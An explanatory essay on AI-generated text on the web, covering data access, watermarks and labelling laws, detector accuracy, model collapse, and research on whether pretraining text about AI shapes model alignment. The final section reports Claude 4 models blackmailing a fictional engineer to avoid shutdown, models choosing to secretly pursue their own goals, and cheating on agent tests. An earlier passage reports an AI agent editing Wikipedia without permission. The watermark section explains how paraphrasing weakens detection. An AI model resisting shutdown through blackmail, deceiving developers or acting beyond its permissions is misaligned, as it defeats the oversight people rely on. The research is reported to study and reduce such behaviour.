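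When site owners shut out AI companies, researchers and archivists often lose access too. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind widely used training collections. In a single year, the owners of the most important and actively maintained sources in one collection, C4, used robots.txt to put more than 28 per cent of the text from those sources off limits. In August 2025 Reddit blocked the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages, from saving most of its site, because AI companies had been copying Reddit posts from the archive.

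The sites that block crawlers are probably better than average, since a spam site has nothing to protect and may want crawlers to visit. Suppose the open web has 600 good pages and 400 bad ones. If the owners of half the good pages block crawlers, the share of bad pages among those still open rises from 40 to 57 per cent, even though nobody has published anything new. Each owner has a sound reason to block crawlers, but together they leave a worse collection of pages for anyone who can't afford a licence to the blocked ones.

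### Sharing the archives from before 2022

Companies that copied the web before chatbots became popular own a record of human writing that later rivals can't collect. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo, Zech and other lawyers and AI researchers, compares this text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments sought out because it was free of fallout. Platforms that stored email, messages and photographs before 2022 hold especially large amounts of human data that was never public. Popular chatbots also collect feedback from millions of users, which helps to train the next model. The most successful companies may therefore be adding the most AI text to the web while depending on it least.

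European competition law offers newcomers only limited help. A regulator can challenge a contract that stops a data owner from selling to anyone else, or make a merger conditional on sharing data. If a company refuses to share, a newcomer has to show that the company dominates a market, that the refusal is an abuse, and that it has no good justification, such as privacy or copyright. These cases take years, and a start-up that depends on investors' money can rarely wait that long. Germany added a rule on access to data in 2021, but it has not yet proved effective.

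Burden and colleagues suggest that governments could require the owners of large clean datasets to share them with anyone who shows a need, particularly newcomers. A trusted body, perhaps an international organisation, would hold the data and charge a royalty each time a developer trained on it. The royalty would depend on how commercially important the training was, and non-commercial research might pay nothing. Part of the money would go to the main contributors and the rest to upkeep. The proposal is partly based on treaties under which countries share plant genes and the profits from them. For sensitive data, a developer could use federated learning, which sends the AI model to the data and returns only the updates to the model.

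The proposal would divide the clean text more fairly without adding to it, and an archive that ends in 2022 has nothing about later medicines or laws. Privacy is a bigger obstacle. People who wrote emails in 2015 didn't agree to let every AI company with a demonstrable need train on those emails. Federated learning reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because models can memorise passages. The case for compulsory sharing also depends on how much AI text really harms training. The proposal acknowledges that this is uncertain, but argues for acting early because contamination will be hard to undo.

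Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy from June 2026 helps to show what such an archive would lack. The taxonomy is a grid whose rows are five resources that people might hold in common: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests of models) and energy. Its columns are Ostrom's eight principles. A data cooperative, for example, belongs in the data row, and its members control how the data is used. The grid also includes federated learning groups, publicly funded computing centres and the volunteers who built an openly licensed language model.

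The archive that Burden and colleagues describe would fill the boundaries and contributions cells in the data row, since it has defined users who pay. It is much weaker on collective choice, because the millions of people who wrote the text would have no obvious say in the rules. Garrido-Merchán also warns of free-riding, projects that call themselves open but aren't, and a shortage of computing power. Even with free access to every page written before 2022, a newcomer would still need a data centre to train a model on them.

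### How a watermark and a signed record work

Provenance labels would make it easier to keep AI text out of a collection. The duty to label falls on whoever makes the generator, although the benefit goes to the people who share the space.

A statistical watermark is a slight bias in the choice of words. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to sort the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It then raises the scores of the green tokens a little before the model picks one, and sorts the vocabulary afresh for the next token. Readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can repeat the sorting and count the green tokens. In *T* tokens of ordinary human text, about half should be green, so the detector calculates

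*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

where *G* is the number of green tokens. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is about 5.7, and the chance of unmarked text scoring that high is roughly one in 130 million.

If someone rewrites the passage so that only a quarter of the original token pairs survive, 50 tokens are still 70 per cent green, but the other 150 return to 50 per cent. The expected green count is then 110, *z* drops to 1.4, and about 9 per cent of human passages would score at least as high. With the same rewriting, a 5,000-token document would still have a *z* of about 7. Watermarks are therefore weakest on short texts such as product reviews and forum answers.

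Watermarks also work poorly where the model has little choice of words, as in computer code or a drug dose. A person who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can leave out the step that adds the watermark. Someone who works out enough of the green lists could put a company's watermark on text its model didn't generate.

A signed provenance record lets people check what made a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The best-known standard comes from C2PA, a coalition that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. When a tool creates an image, it computes a short fingerprint of the file and records what made the image and when. It then signs the fingerprint and the record with a secret key. Anyone can later check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the fingerprint, which won't match the original if even one pixel has changed.

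The signed record is hard to forge but easy to remove. A screenshot doesn't preserve it, and many social media sites strip it when they compress an upload. Text copied from a chat window usually carries no record. A missing record therefore doesn't prove anything about a file's origin, and a valid one shows only that a particular key signed the file. In 2025 Nikon had to revoke certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make it sign a picture it hadn't taken.

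Popular chatbots leave traces in the text people copy from them. Since October 2026, the editing software in every language edition of Wikipedia has looked for those traces in pasted text and warned the person pasting. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check* shows that the developers expected it to miss some text, because chatbot companies keep changing the traces. One tester found that pasting from a phone's clipboard didn't trigger it. Anyone can keep the text despite the warning, so it's mainly useful for well-meaning newcomers who don't know the rule.

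### What the labelling laws require

Three large jurisdictions now require labels, and the differences matter most for written text.

| | Who has to act | Does it cover text? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generators; organisations that publish deepfakes and some AI text | Yes | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market |
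| China's labelling measures | Providers, platforms and users who post | Yes | 1 September 2025 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users; later, large platforms and camera makers | No, only images, video and audio | 2 August 2026 for providers; 2027 for platforms; 2028 for cameras |

Article 50 requires companies that provide generators to mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The owner of a site full of chatbot-written pages about epilepsy drugs could probably avoid the disclosure by having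 an employee read each page and putting a company name at the bottom. A careless reading might be enough, because the Act doesn't define how thorough the review has to be.

A voluntary code of practice provides the technical detail. The European Commission published a first draft in December 2025 and planned to finish the code by June 2026. Under the draft, providers would combine methods, such as signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because no single method was reliable enough.

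China requires more of platforms. Providers of AI generators must add a visible notice to the content and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Platforms then check each upload and label it as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, or as suspected to be AI-generated if the platform only finds signs of AI. A provider may give a user a copy without the visible notice, but it must keep a log for at least six months and make the user responsible for labelling the copy.

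California requires large AI providers to put a hidden disclosure in every image, video and recording their systems generate, to offer users a visible one, and to supply a free tool that checks for their own marks. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users the provenance data they find. The law does not apply to machine-written articles, however many a website publishes.

All three laws share a weakness. If most honest companies label their output, readers may start to assume that unlabeled content is human-made, which would help people who remove the labels pass off AI content as human work.

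### Rules for people who never joined

The main objection to all these protections is that the people who cause the damage don't belong to the community that makes the rules. Alpine herders could recognise a stranger's cow, but a website's operators can identify a crawler by little except its network address and the name it gives itself, both of which are easy to fake. Bug reporters banned from curl came back under new names. InternetUA also reports that Wikipedia blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission, and that the agent then published posts complaining of discrimination against AI.

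Detectors don't solve the problem of AI-generated content in shared spaces, and the evidence about their accuracy conflicts. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites an evaluation by Jabarian and Imas (2025) in which the detector Pangram made almost no errors, even on text altered by "humanizer" tools that disguise AI writing. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that more than 96 per cent of AI-labelled rewrites evaded Pangram and a rival detector after the same kind of treatment. The results may differ because the humanizer tools improved between the two studies.

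Even a good detector would be a poor basis for punishment. Suppose 500 of 10,000 Wikipedia edits are AI-written, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the human ones. It flags 450 AI edits and 95 human ones, so about one flag in six is wrong. If each flag led to a ban, Wikipedia would lose up to 95 honest contributors.

Wiki Education treats a flag for AI-generated text only as a reason to look more closely. The contributor has to point to the source passage that supports each claim. If they can, the text can go back, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A wrongly flagged contributor loses some time, but the check also catches people who invent citations themselves. Of the instructors who received alerts and answered Wiki Education's survey, 87 per cent found the alerts useful. It helps that these students have a teacher and want their work to stay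 online, and that an editor can undo an addition in seconds. arXiv's rule on survey papers works without a detector because moderators control what goes onto the server and a journal's acceptance is hard to fake.

Large AI companies are outsiders too, but they aren't anonymous and will keep needing new text, so Wikipedia can bargain with them by threatening to block their crawlers. That threat is much weaker against a small company that hides its crawler behind thousands of home internet connections, because the company has no reputation to lose and can disappear before anyone bills it.

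These checks depend on AI text failing them. A bug report with a working demonstration of the flaw used to be good evidence of careful work. Stenberg says that producing one now takes a prompt or two, so the effort involved no longer limits how many reports curl receives. If models learn to cite sources accurately, their articles will pass Wikipedia's test of verifiability too. Readers might be better off, but editors would have far more acceptable text to review without any more time to review it.

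The owner of the epilepsy site faces no such check because he publishes on his own domain. He can ignore even a search company's guidelines as long as the pages earn more than they cost.

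## Does AI-generated text degrade the web and the models trained on it?

The owner of the epilepsy site is one publisher among millions. Treating text like his as pollution makes sense only if there is a lot of it and it does measurable damage. Most AI text online carries no watermark or other label, so researchers have to count it with detectors that make mistakes.

### How much of the web contains AI text?

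Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detectors over 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots in the Common Crawl archive, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

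A detector flags some human pages by mistake and misses some AI pages. The simplest correction for both errors is

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20 per cent of all pages as AI-generated, and that it wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of human pages and catches 72 per cent of AI ones. The true share of AI pages is then (0.20 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or about 23 per cent. If the detector caught only 36 per cent of AI pages and still flagged 20 per cent overall, the true share would be about 49 per cent.

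Visokay and colleagues measured the false-positive rate by running their main detector on snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text and nearly every flag was therefore wrong. It flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. They measured the detection rate on collections of text known to come from AI. The detector caught 72 per cent of the fully AI-written English text in one collection, but only 36 per cent of the non-English text in another. Unlike the formula above, their statistical model estimates the errors separately for different kinds of page, allows the error rates to change after 2021, and weights the results to match the whole archive.

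The detection rate is the weaker of the two measurements because it comes from test collections in which much of the text is from 2023-era models. If detectors later became worse at recognising AI text, the data would look much the same as if there were less of it, so the researchers have to assume that any such change was small. They also used a second detector on English pages, but their own model suggests it did hardly better than chance there. The estimate therefore depends mostly on one detector, and the published range of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent is probably too narrow.

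AI text has grown most on sites that few others link to. On the 900 or so best-connected domains, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6 per cent of pages contained AI text in August 2026. The least-connected 99 per cent of domains, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals, account for 79 per cent of the growth since December 2021. This is partly because they hold about 70 per cent of the pages, but AI text has also spread faster on them, rising by 24 percentage points compared with 16 elsewhere.

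A dog walker who asks a chatbot to tidy her price list probably harms nobody. Someone who mostly visits well-known sites comes across less AI text than the 24 per cent in the archive, but a company that trains a model on a random sample of that archive gets the full share.

### Why the estimates differ

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, checked 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In July 2026, 10 per cent of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language sites new to the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, AI had written or helped write about 35 per cent of them.

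| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
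| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published | Mid-2025 | 35% |

Much of the variation comes from the age of the pages. A page from 2015 that hasn't been edited since can't contain text from ChatGPT. If 35 per cent of recent pages contain AI text and older ones contain none, an overall share of 10 per cent means about 29 per cent of pages are recent.

The two 35 per cent figures match partly by luck, because Dolezal and colleagues describe what was new in mid-2025, while the Pew figure covers everything published since November 2022. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and they aren't a random subset. News stories and blog posts probably carry dates more often than a dog walker's price list does.

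Visokay and colleagues find AI text on 33 per cent of English pages and Pew on 10 per cent. This gap is harder to explain, since both used the same open detector on the same archive about a month apart. One reason is that Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of text, about 42 per cent of the archive. Another is that they corrected for AI pages the detector missed, and Pew didn't. If AI text were on 33 per cent of the longer pages and none of the shorter ones, and the detector caught 72 per cent of it, the detector would flag 0.33 × 0.58 × 0.72, or about 14 per cent of all pages. That is close to Pew's figure, but some short pages surely contain AI text too, which would raise the 14 per cent.

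Pew also seems to have used a stricter setting. Its detector flagged only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, and a detector with so few false positives will usually miss more of the text that AI has only lightly edited. Until somebody runs both methods on the same pages, we can say only that AI has written or edited between a tenth and a third of English pages.

### Variety, tone and accuracy

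Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web got worse as the AI share rose. They measured several properties of the new sites in each of 33 monthly samples and checked whether each property changed with that month's share of AI text.

Pages became less varied in meaning. The researchers used software to convert each page's meaning into a list of numbers, then measured how close pairs of pages were. AI pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another than human pages were. The scores were 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for human pages, on a scale where identical pages score 1, so two random AI pages still have very little in common. The tone also became more cheerful, with AI pages scoring about twice as high for positive sentiment as human pages.

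Some of this may reflect who uses AI. Shop pages are cheerful and resemble one another, whether a person or a chatbot writes them. If shops use chatbots more than diarists do, AI pages will look more cheerful and more alike even if chatbots have no effect on the writing. Comparing AI-written shop pages with human-written ones would help to settle this.

The researchers found no significant fall in accuracy, although three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed believed they were seeing more false information. A language model picked out up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online looked them up. Each person checked five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest fall in accuracy.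 It also couldn't detect omissions. A page on lamotrigine would pass if every stated fact was right, even if it didn't mention the patients who need a slower taper.

The result for style is similar. The correlation was 0.24, in the direction most people expected but too weak to count as evidence. The measure was crude because it compared the three-letter sequences that pages shared. Bestvater and colleagues looked for particular habits and found that, since 2023, em dashes have become about twice as frequent and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled, though it is still fairly rare. Web writing has picked up some of the models' mannerisms, but nobody has shown that it all sounds the same.

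The measured damage to readers is small so far. The damage to later models could be larger, because errors might build up as each model trains on text from earlier ones.

### How a model loses variety by learning from itself

The simplest example of model collapse uses a bell curve instead of a language model. The first generation is *n* values drawn from real data that follow a bell curve with variance σ². Each later generation is *n* new values drawn from a bell curve with the mean and variance of the previous generation's values, and the real data are not used again.

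On average, the variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/*n*) each round. The calculated mean is by definition in the middle of the sample, even when the true mean is somewhere else. The values are therefore slightly closer to the calculated mean than to the true one, and the average squared distance comes out too small by σ²/*n*. After *t* rounds, the expected variance is

σ² × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With *n* = 100, 100 rounds leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original variance. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, falls to about 60 per cent of its original value.

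Rare values are affected most. In the original data, about one value in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean. After 100 rounds, only about one in three million would be that high if the mean stayed the same. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, so the final curve is both too narrow and centered in the wrong place.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when calculating the variance stops it from shrinking on average across many runs. But the average stays up only because the variance temporarily grows a lot in a few runs, and in any single run it eventually shrinks to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for defining collapse by what will almost certainly happen in one run, since developers can't afford to train a long series of models many times and take the average.

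More data slows the process enormously. With a million values per round, the curve keeps 99.99 per cent of its variance after 100 rounds. Rare facts don't get the same protection. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of a million, and the model reproduces it at exactly that rate when it writes the next million documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37 per cent

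If a fact was in five of the original documents, the chance of losing it is below 1 per cent. Once it has disappeared, later models can't recover it without the old data or a new human source.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two sources of error besides sampling: a model may be unable to represent the data properly, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. Neither exists in the bell-curve example, and both could make a real model degrade faster.

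Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse famous with a paper in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the damage was minor. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that in an earlier version of the experiment the error rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above that of the first model, so there was a real loss of quality but the models weren't becoming useless.

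### What happens when developers keep the old data

Developers can keep older web data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the training data with new synthetic data in each round and adding the synthetic data to everything collected before.

They worked out the mathematics for a simple linear model. If the first model has error *E* and each round's data replace the last, the error after *k* rounds is *E* × *k*. If the data accumulate, it is

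*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²)

which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64*E*. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times its starting value in one case and 1.63 times in the other. The difference arises because the data from round *k* are only 1/*k* of an accumulated dataset. New noise from that round shifts the model by 1/*k* as much, and the error depends on the square of the shift.

The researchers also trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories. When they replaced the training stories with each model's output, quality fell, and by the eighth round a model with 125 million parameters was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they added each model's stories to the earlier ones instead, test error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset explains only part of this difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly,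 when the researchers replaced the old stories with an ever larger number of synthetic ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping good older data, not whether people need to have written it.

Models that generated faces did less well, slowly getting worse even when the data accumulated. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Average error can stay within a limit while details like these disappear, because few pictures contain them.

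*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the reassuring result to a broader class of statistical models. Under standard assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The paper also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. Nobody has proved which of these results applies to large language models.

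### One per cent synthetic data, and eight definitions

A more pessimistic result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They also studied a simplified model, and asked what happens when a fixed share of the training data is synthetic and the total amount keeps growing. Normally the error would keep falling. In their analysis, it stops falling at a floor of roughly

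*p*² × *D*

where *p* is the synthetic share and *D* measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real thing. They conclude that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that more data no longer improves the model. Giving synthetic data less weight doesn't fix this unless the weight falls almost to zero.

The formula is less alarming than the word "collapse". If *D* is 1, a synthetic share of 1 per cent puts the floor at 0.0001, while a share of 24 per cent puts it at about 0.058, which is 576 times as high. A developer whose data is 1 per cent synthetic would reach the floor only after removing nearly every other source of error.

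Dohmatob and colleagues also count any data that differ from the real distribution as synthetic. Careless human text would therefore raise the floor too, while AI text that perfectly matched the real distribution would not.

The two theories are compatible. An error can stay below a limit, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, and still never fall to zero, as Dohmatob and colleagues found. They appear to conflict because both teams use the word "collapse".

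Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some papers define it as any increase in error, some as error that grows without limit, and others as the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented ones. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that collapse doesn't happen.

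In *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most frightening results depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data. In practice, developers train each new model with more computing power and data, filter the data better, and keep their earlier data. Under those conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or endless rise in average error. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so they are partly judging their own work, but the point about deleting data is hard to dispute.

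Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about time is less reassuring. They take a simple model in which each generation copies items at random from the previous one, and calculate how long it takes until only one item is left. With as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of this total collapse. But in the same process, the one-in-a-million fact has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the first round. They accept that models will lose some rare data, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly.

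### Many models drawing on one pool

Most of these experiments follow a single line of models, each trained on its predecessor's output. On the real web, models from many companies learn from one another's text. Dolezal and colleagues say it is an open question whether the damage depends on a model consuming its own output or also occurs across a mixture of models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* supports the more hopeful answer, that diversity among models reduces the damage.

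The bell curve helps explain why variety might protect the pool. Suppose *m* companies each draw their own *n* values from a shared pool and fit a bell curve to them, and equal amounts of output from all the curves form the next pool. Each curve tends to be slightly too narrow, but the curves have slightly different centres, which restores most of the lost variety. On average, the pool's variance is multiplied by (1 − 1/*mn*) each round instead of (1 − 1/*n*). With ten companies and 100 values each, the pool keeps about 90 per cent of its variance after 100 rounds, compared with 37 per cent for one company.

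The benefit depends on the companies making different mistakes. If all ten fit their curves to the same 100 values, they get ten identical curves and the pool shrinks as fast as before. Real developers fall between these cases. They filter and train differently, but many start from the same Common Crawl pages, and some train on the output of a rival's model. A government that wanted to protect the pool might therefore do more good by keeping developers' data sources varied than by counting AI pages.

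### Why rising capabilities don't settle the matter

Models have become much more capable while AI text has grown from almost none of the web to perhaps a quarter of it. The better bug reports to curl and the new mathematical results are examples. This progress would be very surprising if training on today's web made models worse at everything. It is good evidence against general collapse, and better evidence than any experiment with a 125-million-parameter model, because it concerns the systems people use.

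It doesn't show that AI text does no damage, since developers also added computing power, filtered their data better and improved post-training, and those gains could have outweighed a real loss. A loss would also be hardest to see in mathematics and programming, because software can check the answers there, which lets developers generate new problems for post-training and depend less on the web. Dolezal and colleagues likewise expect AI text to affect pretraining more than post-training.

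No software can check whether three patients on a forum had an unusual reaction to lamotrigine, and a model knows about it only if it learned it from their posts. Suppose one question in 500 on a general test concerns a fact this obscure. If the next version of the model forgot every such fact, its score would fall by 0.2 percentage points, and a gain of 5 points elsewhere would hide the loss.

Experiments give this worry some support. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that adding synthetic data can change how much models gain from more data, and can even make them "un-learn" skills. The paper tested its theory on arithmetic and on text from the Llama 2 model.

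AI-generated text probably threatens recent facts more than old ones. A developer who kept a copy of the web from 2021 can still use it for anything people wrote before then. But a side effect that doctors first noticed in 2025 isn't in that copy, and it may appear on only a few human-written pages among many AI-written ones that don't mention it. People also now post less on some of the public sites where such details used to appear.

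### A test for lost knowledge

A developer could measure the loss directly by training two models that differ only in how much AI text they learn from. It would remove every page that a detector flags from one copy of a recent crawl, and remove an equal amount of randomly chosen text from a second copy, matched to the flagged pages by language, length and kind of site. Matching matters because AI text is concentrated on small commercial sites, so removing it would also change the subjects the model learns about.

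Both models would then answer 5,000 questions on rare facts without searching the web, and another 5,000 on common facts for comparison. Each rare fact would have between one and ten known human sources that stayed in both copies, and half the rare facts would date from after 2022. If each model gets about 40 per cent of the rare questions right, the random choice of questions would typically shift the gap between their scores by about one percentage point. A gap of three points would be hard to dismiss as chance, provided it appeared again when the developer retrained both models from a different random start.

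One such comparison would show how much AI text keeps models from learning rare facts that are still on the web. To find out whether the facts are disappearing, researchers would have to repeat the comparison every year with the same training method and count how many pages in each new crawl still state each fact correctly. This would be expensive because the test needs large models, since small ones retain few rare facts anyway.

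If the filtered model did better only on rare facts, regulators could measure that specific damage and ask who should pay to prevent it. If it did no better on anything, the case for protecting training text would depend on whether the text affects models' behavior rather than their knowledge.

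## Can text on the web make later models misaligned?

The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that text about AI misbehaving makes later models misbehave. The text a model learns to predict in pretraining includes novels, news stories and research papers in which an AI has to make a decision. If the AI in most of these documents lies to avoid being switched off, the model learns to predict that an AI in that position will lie. In a situation that post-training didn't cover, the finished assistant may do what AIs usually do in those documents.

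The web has plenty of this material. Some of it is science fiction, and some comes from safety researchers who want to prevent models from deceiving their developers and so describe in detail how it might happen. Unlike a medical page with careless errors, this text could do damage even if every word were accurate.

### Four models with different reading about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training text said about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed nearly all discussion of AI by replacing about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. For the other two, they added machine-written papers, news articles and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, making up about 1 per cent of the text. The AI chose well in the documents added for one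 model and badly in those added for the other.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is hypothetically designing its own successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers based the other 1,503 on textbooks and used them to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

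| Training text | Misaligned answers, covered questions | Misaligned answers, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions they didn't cover. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is much weaker evidence, because it didn't carry over to those questions and a model that picked answers at random would score 50 per cent.

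Removing existing discussion of AI from the training data is closer to a test of the web as it is, and it cut misaligned answers by 14 to 18 percentage points. But the filter removed text about good AIs as well as bad ones, so the result doesn't show that stories about evil AI caused the misaligned answers. The researchers also trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance.

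All four models then went through the same post-training. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned answer 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given aligned documents. Oddly, the model that had read extra stories about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training if the model has already learned to represent it. But when they added the misaligned documents only near the end of training, some of the damage lasted.

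Adding aligned documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. This lowered scores on tests of general ability by an average of 2 percentage points, compared with 4 points for adding them throughout training.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, about 340 million tokens, and another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones. A third copy got neither. All three then got the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide any effect of the documents.

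The three copies ranked in the expected order on the questions Tice and colleagues had used, but the gaps between them were smaller, and all three gave far fewer misaligned answers than the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

The gaps mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In one, the models continued real ChatGPT conversations that the researchers selected for their tendency to bring out deception. On most chat tests the aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents. The aligned copy did better on a blackmail test, while the misaligned copy did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. The three copies had similar average scores in tests of agents, such as programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating.

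OpenAI has no good explanation for why documents about bad AIs sometimes helped. One guess is that any text about alignment makes the subject more prominent, so the model learns good behaviour faster in later training. The researchers note that 340 million tokens might have been too few. Tice and colleagues got large effects from about 500 million tokens late in training, but their model was much less capable and had probably seen far less other text.

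### Why Claude blackmailed a fictional engineer

In tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The company's paper *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, another part of training might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap in which the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

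They concluded that the gap between the training and the test was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations, while in the test the model handled emails on its own as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a related test when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as if the safety training had attached partly to the name Claude.

To change what the model fell back on, the researchers trained it on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on generated documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

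Training the AI on examples of good behaviour helped less than teaching it the reasons for that behaviour. About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests reduced the misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

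Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they didn't train a model without science fiction to test this. Their results show that good stories help, but they could help even if the bad ones had done no harm.

### Can all three results be right?

The results are fairly consistent with each other if pretraining supplies a default and later training replaces it only in the situations it covers. In both cases, the tests differed from the safety training, so the default could still affect the results. Tice and colleagues used safety examples that mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, but asked their models about deception and power. Claude 4's safety training covered chats, but the test involved an agent.

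OpenAI's result is harder to explain this way, because its models had no safety training and the documents still made little difference in realistic tests. Reasoning training may have changed the models' behaviour more than the documents did. The documents also differed, as OpenAI used scenarios in which an AI makes a good or bad choice, while Anthropic's material focused more on principles and character. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which could strengthen what the models had learned from the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. These explanations are guesses, because nobody has tested both sets of documents with both companies' training methods.

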